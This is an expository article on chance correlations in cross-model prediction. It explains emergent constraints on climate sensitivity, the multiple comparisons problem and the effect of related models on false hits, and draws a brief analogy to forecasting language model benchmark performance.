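# Searching for predictors across models: chance correlations in climate ensembles and AI benchmarks

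## Predicting one property of a model from another

Prediction across models is a way to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe yet, called the target. A researcher gathers a set of models, called an ensemble, in which the target varies, and looks for a predictor, which is something measurable today that rises or falls with the target across the ensemble. If the two move together closely enough, measuring the predictor in the real world helps estimate the target. Climate scientists use this method to estimate how strongly the planet will respond to carbon dioxide, and AI researchers use a similar method to forecast how well language models will do on difficult tasks.

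A climate ensemble holds a few dozen models at most, but each model produces thousands of quantities that could serve as predictors. Anyone who tests enough of them will find some that correlate with the target by chance. Statisticians call this weakness of the method the multiple comparisons problem.

### Climate models and climate sensitivity

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice by solving equations for the movement of air, water and heat. The program divides the globe into cells and calculates how the state of each cell changes over time. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, gives the size of a typical modern atmosphere as about 200 by 200 by 100 cells, or four million. Each cell is then roughly 200 kilometres wide at the equator, far larger than a cloud.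 Modellers therefore replace clouds and other small-scale processes with approximate formulas that depend on the quantities the program does calculate, which is called parameterization. There are usually several defensible formulas for a process. Modelling groups choose different ones, and their models give different futures from the same emissions.

Climate models differ widely in their equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Williamson's *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* gives a range of 1.84 to 5.68 °C for the latest generation of models, a factor of three. These figures are estimates, because a model needs thousands of simulated years to reach equilibrium and most groups extrapolate from shorter runs. Clouds account for much of the spread. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so a model will warm further if warming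 thins them out. Williamson and colleagues report that the overall effect of clouds in the latest generation ranges from mildly damping warming (−0.36 watts per square metre for each degree) to strongly amplifying it (+1.17).

Weather forecasters face a similar problem with hurricanes, and they solve it by checking their forecasts against each season's storms and keeping the formulas that work. Climate scientists cannot do this, because the planet is warming only once and the result will be known too late to be useful. For decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, gave the likely range of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) as 1.5 to 4.5 °C. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C only in 2021, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

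Climate scientists have a standard way of comparing models. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling groups run the same experiments and share the output. The project has numbered generations, of which CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 are relevant here, and studies typically use between 10 and 40 models. Some researchers build a different kind of ensemble by varying the internal settings of a single model. Correlations are easy to find in such an ensemble because every member shares the same equations, but they do not always hold in other ensembles. In variants of one British model, one part of the cloud response correlated strongly with climate sensitivity, but the correlation was absent in ensembles of separately built models, though those were smaller.

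### An emergent constraint, step by step

An emergent constraint narrows the estimate of a future climate response by combining a real-world observation with a relation, found across climate models, between the observed quantity and that response. The relation is called "emergent" because it appears only across the ensemble, not within a single model. The standard example comes from *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change* (Hall and Qu, 2006).

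Albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. Snow has a high albedo, so when warming melts it, the darker ground underneath absorbs more sunlight and warms the region further, a process called snow albedo feedback. Hall and Qu split the strength of this feedback into two factors. The first is how much a change in the ground's albedo alters the amount of sunlight the whole planet reflects, and the second is how much the ground's albedo changes for each degree of warming. Most models agreed on the first factor to within 10% but differed threefold on the second, so Hall and Qu chose the second as the quantity to predict. They computed it for 17 models by dividing the change in April albedo over land north of 30°N between the 20th and 22nd centuries by the change in April temperature.

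Between April and May each year, the same land warms and loses snow. The predictor is the change in albedo between those two months divided by the change in temperature. This is the same kind of number as the target, measured over weeks instead of centuries.

The next step is to plot each model as a point, predictor on the horizontal axis and target on the vertical, and to fit a straight line. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the points follow such a line:

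r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here X is the predictor and Y the target. The numerator is their covariance, which is positive when models with a high X also tend to have a high Y, and the σ terms are their standard deviations. Dividing by these removes the units and keeps r between −1 and 1. The points lie exactly on a line when r is −1 or 1, and have no linear relation when r is 0. The square of r is the share of the target's variance that the line accounts for. Hall and Qu found an r² of 0.92, which makes r about 0.96. The slope was also close to one, so a model's seasonal figure nearly equals its figure for the coming centuries. They attribute this to snow responding so quickly to warmth that a thaw over a few weeks closely resembles one over a century.

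Hall and Qu estimated the real-world seasonal figure from nearly 20 years of satellite albedo data and temperature records. Three models came very close to it, eleven had feedback that was too weak, and three had feedback that was too strong. Hall and Qu acknowledged that the satellite instruments measured reflected light in a single visible channel, and that converting this to total albedo introduces errors that are hard to quantify. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite estimate of the April-to-May drop in albedo were twice the true value.

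Hall and Qu did not go on to compute a narrowed estimate of the target. Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018), in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, did so for 25 models from CMIP5. Reading the answer straight off the line would overstate its precision, because the points scatter around the line and the observation has an error of its own. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, the two sources of doubt combine in one formula:

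(variance of target after observation) / (variance before) = 1 − r² / (1 + σ_obs² / σ_X²)

Here σ_obs is the error of the observation and σ_X is the spread of the predictor across models. With a perfect observation, the right-hand side falls to 1 − r², so the correlation limits how much any measurement can help. With a very poor observation, it approaches 1, which means the observation adds almost no information.

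In the CMIP5 snow case, r was 0.86. The observed seasonal figure was −0.87% per degree, meaning that albedo drops by 0.87 percentage points for each degree of warming. Its error was 0.04, and the spread across models was 0.244. With these values, the formula leaves 28% of the original variance, which roughly halves the standard deviation. Bowman and colleagues give an interval of −1.25 to −0.58% per degree for the future feedback. Their regression figures imply that the models alone would have given roughly −1.5 to −0.3. The observation narrows the interval but hardly moves its centre, because it fell almost exactly on the average of the models.

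The snow relation has also held up in later models. Hall and Qu found it in models from CMIP3, and it appeared again in CMIP5, though somewhat looser. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found it equally strong in CMIP6. Hall and Qu could not have selected their predictor in 2006 to suit models that did not exist yet, so these later results are much better evidence than the original correlation alone. They also expected that modellers would correct the seasonal errors and that the projections would then converge, but the spread in the seasonal figure was about as wide in CMIP6 as in CMIP5. Thackeray and colleagues attribute this partly to a few outlying models that simulate snow cover and surface albedo poorly.

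Even when a relation holds in every generation of models, applying it to the real climate requires a further assumption. In *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, the statisticians Williamson and Sansom (2019) point out that the usual calculation treats the real climate as one more model, scattered around the same line by the same amount, which they consider indefensible. If every model omits a process that matters for the target, the real climate may lie well off the line, and the standard interval will be too narrow. They propose extra terms that let the real slope, intercept and scatter differ from those of the models, with the size of the terms depending on how far one trusts the physical argument. That argument is strong for snow but considerably weaker for many of the predictors that researchers have proposed for ECS.

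### What a single significance test establishes

Suppose a researcher has 28 models and tests one predictor that is unrelated to the target. The 28 pairs of values will almost always show some correlation by chance. The p-value is the probability that unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, whether positive or negative. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%.

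To get the p-value, the researcher converts r into a quantity whose behaviour under pure chance is known:

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of models. If predictor and target are unrelated, the models are independent of one another and the values are roughly normal, then t follows a standard curve, Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 28 models, chance pushes t beyond ±2.06 in 5% of cases. Solving for r gives the threshold: a single test at the 5% level needs an absolute r of about 0.37. Small ensembles set the bar higher, at about 0.63 for 10 models, and larger ones lower it, to about 0.31 for 40.

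A correlation of 0.37 is of little use for prediction. It accounts for 14% of the variance in the target, and by the formula above even a perfect observation would reduce the standard deviation by only about 7%. A correlation that is significant at this level would seldom arise by chance alone, but it can still be a poor predictor. Hall and Qu's result is both significant and useful for prediction. With 17 models and an r of 0.96, t is about 13 and the p-value is far below one in a million.

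A researcher who tests one worthless predictor at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of declaring it significant. A p-value of 5% is easy to misread as a 5% chance that the relation is an accident, but that probability also depends on how plausible the relation was beforehand, which the p-value does not reflect. The one-in-twenty error rate holds only if the models are independent and the researcher chose the predictor before looking at the correlations. Climate models are not entirely independent, since some groups share code and some submit several versions of the same model.

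### From climate models to language models

AI researchers follow much the same steps with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. The predictors are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. The target is performance on a harder task, perhaps one that is expensive to run or that most current models fail. The researcher fits a line or curve across existing models, then uses it to estimate a new model's performance on the harder task from its benchmark scores, just as the satellite record was used for snow. A fit of this kind across many developers' models is called an observational scaling law. As with climate models, the models are often related. Developers tend to release a model family, a group of language models of different sizes that share much the same training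 data and methods, and its members resemble one another more than they resemble a competitor's models.

Researchers in both fields have to choose a predictor. Hall and Qu started from a physical process and tested the one quantity it suggested. ECS has no such obvious counterpart in the present climate, because many processes contribute to it, and researchers have proposed a wide variety of predictors. Excluding those that rely on ancient climates, the ECS estimates listed by Williamson and colleagues range from 2.5 to 4.5 °C. That 2 °C span is narrower than the 3 °C span of the IPCC's old likely range, but the estimates still differ clearly. Some researchers have instead suggested screening, which means computing the correlation for every available quantity and keeping the strongest. The largest search of this kind covered 41,741 candidates. The threshold of 0.37 applies to a single predictor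 chosen in advance, not to one picked from thousands.

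## How strong a correlation chance produces in a search

If a researcher tests 41,741 worthless predictors on 28 models, about 5% of them, or 2,087, will pass the 0.37 threshold by chance. A researcher who screens candidates looks only at the strongest correlations, perhaps 0.7 and above, and needs to know how many of those chance alone would produce.

### The spread of r between unrelated quantities

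A list of random numbers, one for each of n models, can be treated as an arrow once its average is subtracted and it is rescaled to a length of one. The correlation coefficient between two such lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average removes one dimension, so the arrows lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions.

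With four models, that space has three dimensions, and the tips of the arrows lie on an ordinary sphere. If the target's arrow points to the north pole, r is the height of the candidate's tip above or below the equatorial plane. Slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so a random point is equally likely to lie at any height. This means r is uniform between −1 and 1. Three in ten unrelated candidates will have an absolute correlation above 0.7, and one in ten will have one above 0.9.

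In spaces of more dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so r stays closer to zero. For independent, normally distributed values, the probability density of r is

f(r) ∝ (1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2)

For four models, the exponent is zero and the distribution is uniform. The curve narrows as n rises. Its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.58 for four models and 0.19 for 28.

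The t statistic from the single significance test is another way to express the same distribution. For an r of 0.7 across 28 models, t is 0.7 × √(26/0.51), or 5.0. With 26 degrees of freedom, t falls beyond ±5.0 by chance in about one of every 29,600 tests, a p-value of 0.0000338.

### The expected number of false hits

If m candidates are all unrelated to the target, and each has a probability p of passing the threshold by chance, the expected number of false hits is

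expected false hits = m × p

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, compared 41,741 candidate predictors with the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 28 models and counted an absolute correlation above 0.7 as strong. If the models were independent, each candidate would have a 0.0000338 probability of a strong correlation by chance, so the search would produce 1.4 of them on average.

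The models are not fully independent, however. If eight of the 28 were exact copies of others, they would only repeat points already on the plot, and chance correlations would be about as strong as they are among 20 models. The n in the formula should therefore be the effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related ones. Caldwell and colleagues put it at roughly 24. The table gives the formula's results for several values of n. Its last column is the absolute correlation that, on average, one of the 41,741 candidates will exceed by chance.

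| Effective number of models | Chance that one unrelated candidate exceeds 0.7 | Expected false hits among 41,741 | Level that one candidate exceeds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 in 10 | 12,522 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 1 in 41 | 1,010 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,700 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 1 in 7,100 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 1 in 29,600 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 1 in 2 million | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The number of false hits depends far more on the number of models than on the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates doubles the false hits, whereas going from 28 independent models to 20 multiplies them by about 17. A modest error in judging how closely the models are related can therefore change whether chance is a plausible explanation for a search's hits.

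The last column is the natural comparison for the strongest correlation found in a search. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) makes this comparison for a fit based on 25 selected gene measurements, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. It compares that fit with the best fits that 25 selected measurements could reach by chance. Even a correlation this high is hard to claim as genuine if it is no higher than the 90th or 95th percentile of those chance fits.

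*Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, a lecture on screening by the climate scientist Timothy DelSole (2010), quotes a rule that Gilbert Walker published in 1914 while looking for predictors of the Indian monsoon. If the correlation between two unrelated variables has probability c of staying below some level, then m independent correlations of this kind all stay below it with probability c^m. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With 41,741 independent candidates and 28 independent models, the chance that at least one correlation exceeds 0.7 is about 76%.

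### What changes when the candidates are related

Climate variables are also related to one another. Air temperature at one height resembles temperature at the next, and a January average resembles a winter average. Walker's rule fails here because it multiplies probabilities, which is valid only for independent events. The expected number of false hits is still m × p, because expected values can be added whether or not the events are independent.

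The variation around that average does change. If V is the number of false hits, its variance is

Var(V) = m p (1 − p) + Σ [P(i and j both pass) − p²]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates i and j. For independent candidates, every term in the sum is zero. For related ones, the two pass together more often than independence would allow, so the terms are positive, and there are about 1.7 billion of them in a search of 41,741.

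As an extreme example, suppose the 41,741 candidates were really about 417 different quantities, each present in 100 identical copies. With 28 independent models, about 98.6% of searches would produce no false hits, and nearly all of the remaining 1.4% would produce exactly 100. The average number of false hits per search would still be 1.4, but the standard deviation would rise from 1.2 to about 12. A researcher who found 100 strong correlations might take them for overwhelming evidence when they were all copies of one chance correlation.

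Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, derived a variance formula of this kind for genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes on a few samples, and concluded that the formula for independent tests is inadequate. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (2022) proves, under conditions it describes as mild, that the share of hits that are false also varies more when the tests are related. It also reports simulations in which this happened even when some of those conditions failed.

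Weather and climate data contain much of this repetition. DelSole estimated that April maps of seven atmospheric variables, such as sea-level pressure and wind at different heights, contain only about 500 independent series in total. The map of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard chart of the middle atmosphere, accounted for just 28. Temperature in the middle and upper tropical atmosphere is closely tied to many other tropical quantities. Caldwell and colleagues point out that if ECS happened to vary across models in the same way as this temperature, a very large number of candidate predictors would correlate with it, and far fewer would if it happened to follow the heat flux near the North Pole. The number of strong correlations therefore depends partly on how many versions of each quantity the archive contains.

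### Two experiments with random numbers

Two groups of climate researchers and statisticians have used imitation models that contain no physics to demonstrate the problem. Williamson and colleagues made each "model" a random number generator that produces 100 outputs. They correlated every output with every other across the ensemble, which gives 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950 pairs, and repeated this for ensembles of different sizes.

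With five such models, the density formula implies that about 19% of the pairs, some 930, will have an absolute correlation above 0.7. With 30 models, the expected number of such pairs is 0.08, so most ensembles of that size would contain none. Williamson and colleagues note that the share of strong correlations depends on the number of models and does not rise with the number of outputs. The count does rise, because more outputs make more pairs. Williamson and colleagues call their example a deliberately unrealistic worst case, since physics links the outputs of real climate models.

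Williamson and Sansom ran a larger version with 430,000 random numbers, arranged as 43 models with 10,000 outputs each. The strongest absolute correlation between any two outputs usually fell between 0.7 and 0.85, well above the level at which researchers propose emergent constraints. Most studies have fewer than 43 models available, so adding a few more would not prevent chance correlations this strong.

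Both experiments search all pairs of outputs, however, while a search for predictors of ECS has a fixed target. Williamson and Sansom's 10,000 outputs form almost 50 million pairs, but only 9,999 of those pairs would include a given target. With 43 models, chance would produce on average one correlation above about 0.56 among those 9,999 pairs, compared with one above about 0.74 among all the pairs. The range of 0.7 to 0.85 therefore overstates what chance would produce in a search of that size for predictors of ECS. It does apply when a researcher looks through a climate archive for any interesting relation between a present quantity and a future one, and decides on the target afterwards.

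### Screening in monsoon forecasts and regression

In his lecture, DelSole repeats the random-number experiment with a real target, Indian summer monsoon rainfall. He generated 200 random series, correlated each with the rainfall record and kept the best, which had a correlation of 0.38 over 57 years. For a single predictor chosen in advance, that correlation would have a p-value below 1%.

Selection can also happen while a predictor is being built. Seasonal forecasters commonly correlate rainfall with sea surface temperature at every point of the ocean, then combine the temperatures into one series, giving most weight to the places with the strongest correlations. DelSole built two predictors this way, one from January to March temperatures and one from April to June. Together they accounted for 74% of the variance in monsoon rainfall from 1950 to 1989, with a nominal p-value of about 2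 in 100 billion. For 1990 to 2006, which he had withheld, the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall was −0.12. The p-value was so small because it was calculated as if he had fixed the two series in advance, although he had built them from the rainfall record they were supposed to predict.

In another test, DelSole matched the rainfall record with randomly chosen sea temperature fields. The resulting maps looked plausible, with large coherent patches of positive and negative correlation, and R² was 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the real data. A coherent pattern on a map is therefore weak evidence of a physical connection, since neighbouring parts of the ocean warm and cool together. He also compared the predictors behind the India Meteorological Department's 2006 forecast with the six best of 200 random series, and concluded that some operational forecasts show no more skill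 than screening alone would produce. Meteorologists call skill that comes from screening alone "artificial skill". *Strategies for assessing skill and significance of screening regression models* (Lanzante, 1984) provides charts for judging it, but only for predictors that are independent of one another.

The best-known demonstration is in the statistician David Freedman's 1983 paper *A note on screening regression equations*. Freedman generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, and used 50 of the columns to predict the other one. He then dropped the predictors that looked unpromising and refitted the regression to the same data. He did this ten times. In *Freedman's paradox* (2017), the blogger Alexej repeated the procedure 1,000 times, refitting with only the predictors whose p-value was below 25% in the first fit.

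The first fit had an average R² of 0.50, which 50 predictors and 100 rows will produce by chance. The standard test of the whole regression allows for this, so the average p-value was also 0.50, as expected for random data. After screening, R² fell to 0.31 and the average p-value fell to 0.011. The second regression explained less but appeared far more significant, because the test corrected only for the dozen or so predictors that remained and not for all 50 that were available at the start. Someone who saw only the second regression couldn't detect this problem from its p-value.

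### Real relations look stronger than they are

Screening also inflates real correlations. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true correlation of 0.4 with ECS, and a researcher measures them across 28 independent models. The measured values will scatter around 0.4, and the researcher will choose the highest.

Fisher's z transformation makes it possible to calculate how high that will be. The scatter of r is lopsided when the true correlation is not zero, but the transformed value

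z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

has a nearly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). A true r of 0.4 becomes a z of 0.424, and for 28 models the standard deviation is 0.2. The largest of 100 independent normal errors lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the best candidate has a z of about 0.424 + 2.51 × 0.2, or 0.925. Converting this back gives an r of 0.73.

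The selected predictor therefore appears to account for 53% of the variance in ECS but really accounts for 16%. In another set of models its correlation would be about 0.4, because it is no better than the other 99 candidates and chance only happened to raise its correlation the most in the first set. Related candidates would share some of their errors, which would reduce the exaggeration. If the 100 candidates were equivalent to ten independent ones, the best would have a correlation of about 0.62.

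A fixed threshold has a similar effect. A candidate with a true correlation of 0.4 will exceed 0.7 across 28 models only about once in 75 times, and when it does, the observed correlation will be at least 0.3 too high. A researcher who keeps only correlations above 0.7 will therefore discard nearly all the moderately good predictors and overstate the strength of the few that remain. Caldwell and colleagues think this probably matters for ECS, because they doubt that any single feature of today's climate controls most of a planet's response to carbon dioxide. If they are right, the real correlations are weak, and a search for strong ones is likely to miss them.

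Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, measured the exaggeration in a simulation. They created 1,000 data sets of 40 observations, in which one predictor had a small real effect of 0.05 and seven had none. They applied stepwise selection, which automatically adds and removes predictors according to their p-values. When the procedure selected the real predictor, the average estimate of its effect was 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the procedure selected it mainly in data sets where chance had made the effect look large.

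### Why the estimate of ECS comes out too narrow

Screening for a high r is the same as screening for a small scatter of the models around the fitted line. The researcher therefore underestimates the scatter, and the emergent constraint narrows the estimate of ECS too much.

With a perfect observation, the apparent r of 0.73 in the example above would reduce the standard deviation of ECS by 31%, but the true r of 0.4 justifies a reduction of only 8%. A worthless predictor justifies no reduction, yet the best of 41,741 worthless predictors across 28 independent models will typically have an r of about 0.71 and appear to reduce the standard deviation by 30%.

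A chance correlation can also shift the central estimate. Suppose the models' ECS values average 3.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the real-world value of a worthless predictor is one standard deviation above the models' average for that predictor. If the chance correlation is 0.71, the fitted line gives an ECS of 4.2 °C. Ignoring the error in the line itself, the 90% interval runs from 3.1 to 5.4 °C. The observation contained no information about ECS, so the interval should have stayed at 1.9 to 5.1 °C. The researcher would wrongly exclude an ECS of 3 °C.

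Statisticians have studied this bias in more general settings. *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* (2010) shows that variables selected for their correlation with the outcome partly fit the random noise in the data set, so the remaining noise looks too small. The underestimate grows as the researcher adds more such variables. *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* (1992) reports that the problem becomes a practical concern once there is more than one variable for every four observations. With 28 models, eight candidates are enough to pass that point, and the search for predictors of ECS had almost 1,500 candidates per model.

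Lukacs and colleagues measured how stepwise selection affects confidence intervals, using 40 observations and 20 worthless predictors. A 95% interval should contain the true effect, here zero, 95% of the time. For the predictors that stepwise selection kept, it did so only 42% of the time. They used a lenient entry threshold of 15%, the default in their software. With a threshold of 5%, none of the selected predictors' intervals would have contained the true effect, because a predictor passes at the 5% level only if its 95% interval excludes zero. A stricter threshold lets fewer worthless predictors through but makes the intervals for those that pass more misleading.

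Widening the interval after the search only partly solves the problem. Williamson and Sansom's method, which allows the real climate to depart from the models' line, produces a wider range for ECS when a researcher has less confidence in the physical argument. But lower confidence does not move the central estimate, which depends on the observation and the fitted line. If the slope of that line arose by chance in the search, the wider range is centred on the wrong value. Williamson and Sansom advise against using their method, even at its lowest confidence setting, for constraints that come only from data mining.

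## The search of 41,741 climate predictors

With 28 independent climate models, a search of 41,741 predictors with no predictive value would produce about 1.4 correlations above 0.7 by chance, and with 24 models it would produce about six. Caldwell and colleagues first found more strong correlations in the real archive than chance could explain, but the excess disappeared when they accounted for similarities between models.

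### From 1,700 candidates to 41,741

By 2014, climate scientists had reported strong correlations between ECS and many different present-day quantities, including the seasonal cycle of surface temperature, subtropical humidity and the contrast in cloud amount between the tropics and the middle latitudes. Huber, Mahlstein and colleagues (2011) had already searched for such correlations systematically in *Constraints on climate sensitivity from radiation patterns in climate models*, computing simple indices of the global pattern of radiation in the CMIP3 models and looking for ones that correlated with ECS. According to Caldwell and colleagues, the search covered 1,700 combinations of metric and region from 28 radiation variables.

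Several indices correlated highly with ECS, including one for the effect of clouds on the infrared radiation that reaches the ground. Using satellite measurements, Huber and colleagues obtained a best estimate of 3.3 °C for ECS, with a likely range of 2.7 to 4.0 °C. Seven other observational data sets gave best estimates between 3.3 and 3.6 °C. The choice of observations therefore made little difference, but this agreement does not protect against chance correlations, because all eight estimates rely on relations across the same models.

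In a conference abstract with the same title, Huber, Knutti and colleagues (2009) had based an estimate on indices with an absolute correlation above 0.5. That threshold is lenient for a search, because across 20 independent models an unrelated candidate exceeds it about once in 40 tries, and 1,700 such candidates would produce about 42 of these correlations by chance. Both versions warn that the ranges cannot properly be interpreted as probabilities.

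Caldwell and colleagues made the search about 25 times larger and focused on its statistical significance. They used 28 models from CMIP5. *A Bit More Sensitive…* (Mann and Schmidt, 2014) gives the ECS range for that generation of models as 2.1 to 4.7 °C. For each of 48 climate variables, they computed the average, the year-to-year standard deviation and the size of the seasonal cycle over a range of latitude bands, seasons and heights in the atmosphere. Each combination gives one number per model, so a candidate predictor is a list of 28 numbers. They standardized each list by subtracting the average across models and dividing by the standard deviation.

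The total works out to about 290 combinations of band, season and height for each statistic of each variable, so many candidates are closely related. The search was also not exhaustive. Its three statistics do not include ratios like Hall and Qu's snow predictor, which divides the seasonal change in one variable by the seasonal change in another.

### The first test

Caldwell and colleagues needed to test for field significance, which means that a collection of correlations contains more strong ones than chance would produce. Meteorologists had developed tests for this on maps, where neighbouring points are related in space and time. The candidate predictors in a climate archive are also related across variables, and the models are related to each other, so it is hard to estimate an effective sample size or build realistic imitation data.

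In their first, simple version, they replaced the 28 values of ECS with 28 random numbers, correlated these with all 41,741 candidates and counted the absolute correlations above 0.7. They repeated this 1,000 times to get a distribution of the counts that chance could produce, and took its 95th percentile as the threshold for significance.

The test randomized only ECS, so each random target was compared with the same correlated candidates as the real one. Replacing the candidates with random numbers would have removed the correlations between them and made the spread of counts too narrow.

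The real count was above the 95th percentile, but Caldwell and colleagues present this result only to show that the test is flawed. Drawing 28 separate random numbers preserves the relations between candidates but destroys any relation between the ECS values of similar models. The high count therefore doesn't establish that any of the strongest correlations reflect a physical connection with ECS.

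### Removing related candidates and related models

To find out which kind of relation mattered, they thinned the archive, first by candidate and then by model.

To reduce redundancy among the candidates, they repeatedly found the two most strongly correlated lists and deleted one at random until a chosen number remained. The count of strong correlations fell steadily as the archive shrank, because there were fewer chances to find one. The significance result did not change, because the random targets were compared with the same smaller archive and their counts fell too. Redundancy therefore affected the number of hits but did not explain why the real count looked significant.

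Caldwell and colleagues then did the same with the models, repeatedly deleting one model from the most similar pair. They chose which one to delete at random, so they ran the whole procedure 20 times and averaged the results. Chance produces more strong correlations when there are fewer models. As the number of models fell from 28 to 22, the count of strong correlations changed for the random targets but hardly changed for the real ECS.

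They confirmed the explanation by deleting eight models, leaving 20, and then adding duplicates of the remaining models to bring the ensemble back to 28. Adding the duplicates did not change the number of strong correlations with ECS.

Suppose an ensemble contains 14 independent models, each entered twice, for a nominal total of 28. Every correlation with ECS is the same as it would be across the 14 originals, so chance would produce about 220 correlations above 0.7 among 41,741 unrelated candidates. A researcher who estimates this number by drawing 28 separate random values for each candidate will get an average of only 1.4, because the two copies of a model receive different values when they should share one. The search would then appear to have found far more strong correlations than expected by chance.

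The CMIP5 models are much less redundant than that. The real count stayed roughly constant until four or more models were removed, so Caldwell and colleagues put the effective number of models at about 24. The real count was roughly equal to the 95th percentile of the counts from random targets for 24 models. The correction turned a clear finding into a borderline one, and the outcome depends on an estimate read off a curve that is nearly flat down to 22 models. At 22, the expected number of false hits would be 12, twice the figure for 24.

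### Why climate models resemble one another

CMIP accepts every model that follows its rules for running and reporting the experiments, and nobody selects the models to represent different ways of simulating the climate. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) notes that contributors range from long-established modelling centres to new groups that run a version of somebody else's model. Centres also submit several versions of their own model, for example one with a finer grid or an added vegetation component, under different names.

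Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that these relations can be detected from model output alone. They grouped models by the similarity of their temperature or precipitation patterns in control simulations, in which greenhouse gas levels are held constant. Models tended to group together if they came from the same institution, shared a version of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

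*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), a follow-up by Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, covered the generation of models that Caldwell and colleagues searched. It found that most models were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. It concluded that the CMIP5 models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation. They did agree better with observations than older models, and the poorest models had dropped out.

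Names and institutions are only a rough guide to these ties. Merrifield and colleagues place five differently named CMIP6 models in one family because their simulated climates are so similar, probably because all five use the same atmospheric component from the UK Met Office. Two of the five are ACCESS-CM2 and KACE-1-0-G, whose names don't show the connection. ACCESS-ESM1-5, which is related to ACCESS-CM2, is not in the family, probably because it uses an older atmospheric component. In CMIP5, one model from the American laboratory GFDL was more similar to other centres' models than to two of GFDL's own.

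Some model families have grown quickly. *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy’* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) counts 3 configurations in the family labelled CCM in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6. Treating every configuration as a separate data point would therefore give that family about ten times as many points in CMIP6 as in CMIP3.

### Newer estimates of the number of independent models

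Estimates of the effective number of models differ because researchers measure similarity in different ways. Pennell and Reichler (2010) questioned the assumption that different models supply statistically independent information. They used two methods to calculate the amount of unique information in 24 models' simulations of broad aspects of the 20th-century climate. Both methods gave an effective number much smaller than 24. Each additional model contributed less new information than the one before, and the similarities extended across all the models, not only those from the same centre.

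Merrifield and colleagues compared maps of surface temperature and sea-level pressure, averaged over 1905 to 2005. They masked regions where all models look alike and regions where repeated runs of a single model differ a lot, then measured the average distance between the maps of each pair of simulations. A group of models counts as a family if its members are all closer to each other than to any outsider, and if each member's median distance from the rest is below 0.56, on a scale where the average distance for each variable is 1.

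The researchers acknowledge that this cut-off is subjective. They chose it so that the crowded centre of CMIP6 would not merge into one large family, then checked the resulting families against published descriptions of the models. By this definition, the 37 named models they took from CMIP6, the newer generation, form 19 independent groups, and the 29 they took from CMIP5 form 20.

The table applies the formula for expected false hits to these figures, for a search of 41,741 unrelated candidates with a threshold of 0.7.

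| Source and ensemble | Named models | Independent models or groups | False hits expected if every name counts | False hits expected at the lower number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues, CMIP5 | 28 | about 24 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Merrifield and colleagues, CMIP5 | 29 | 20 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Merrifield and colleagues, CMIP6 | 37 | 19 | 0.06 | 35 |

Finding 20 strong correlations in a repeat of the search in CMIP6 would look like overwhelming evidence if there were 37 independent models, but like an ordinary result if there were 19. Neither 37 nor 19 is exactly right. Members of one family still differ in ECS, so a family carries more information than a single model. But the families may resemble one another in the general way that Pennell and Reichler describe, which would lower the effective number of independent models.

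For CMIP5, the newer grouping supports Caldwell and colleagues' suspicion that chance produced strong correlations. Their estimate of 24 is probably higher because their method detects near-copies, whereas the later study's families include more loosely related models. If the true figure is closer to 20, chance explains more strong correlations than their rough correction allowed for.

Related models also affect the distribution of the target, ECS. Merrifield and colleagues weighted CMIP6 families equally by drawing one member at random from each, 10,000 times. The median ECS fell by 0.43 °C to 3.44 °C, because high-sensitivity models happened to belong to larger families. In CMIP5, the same procedure moved the median by only 0.11 °C. A predictor that merely identifies one large family of high-sensitivity models could therefore correlate with ECS across CMIP6 even if it had nothing to do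 with the physics of warming.

### The meta-model test

Caldwell and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on choosing which models to delete, so they replaced the related models with a smaller number of unrelated mixtures of them, which they call meta-models.

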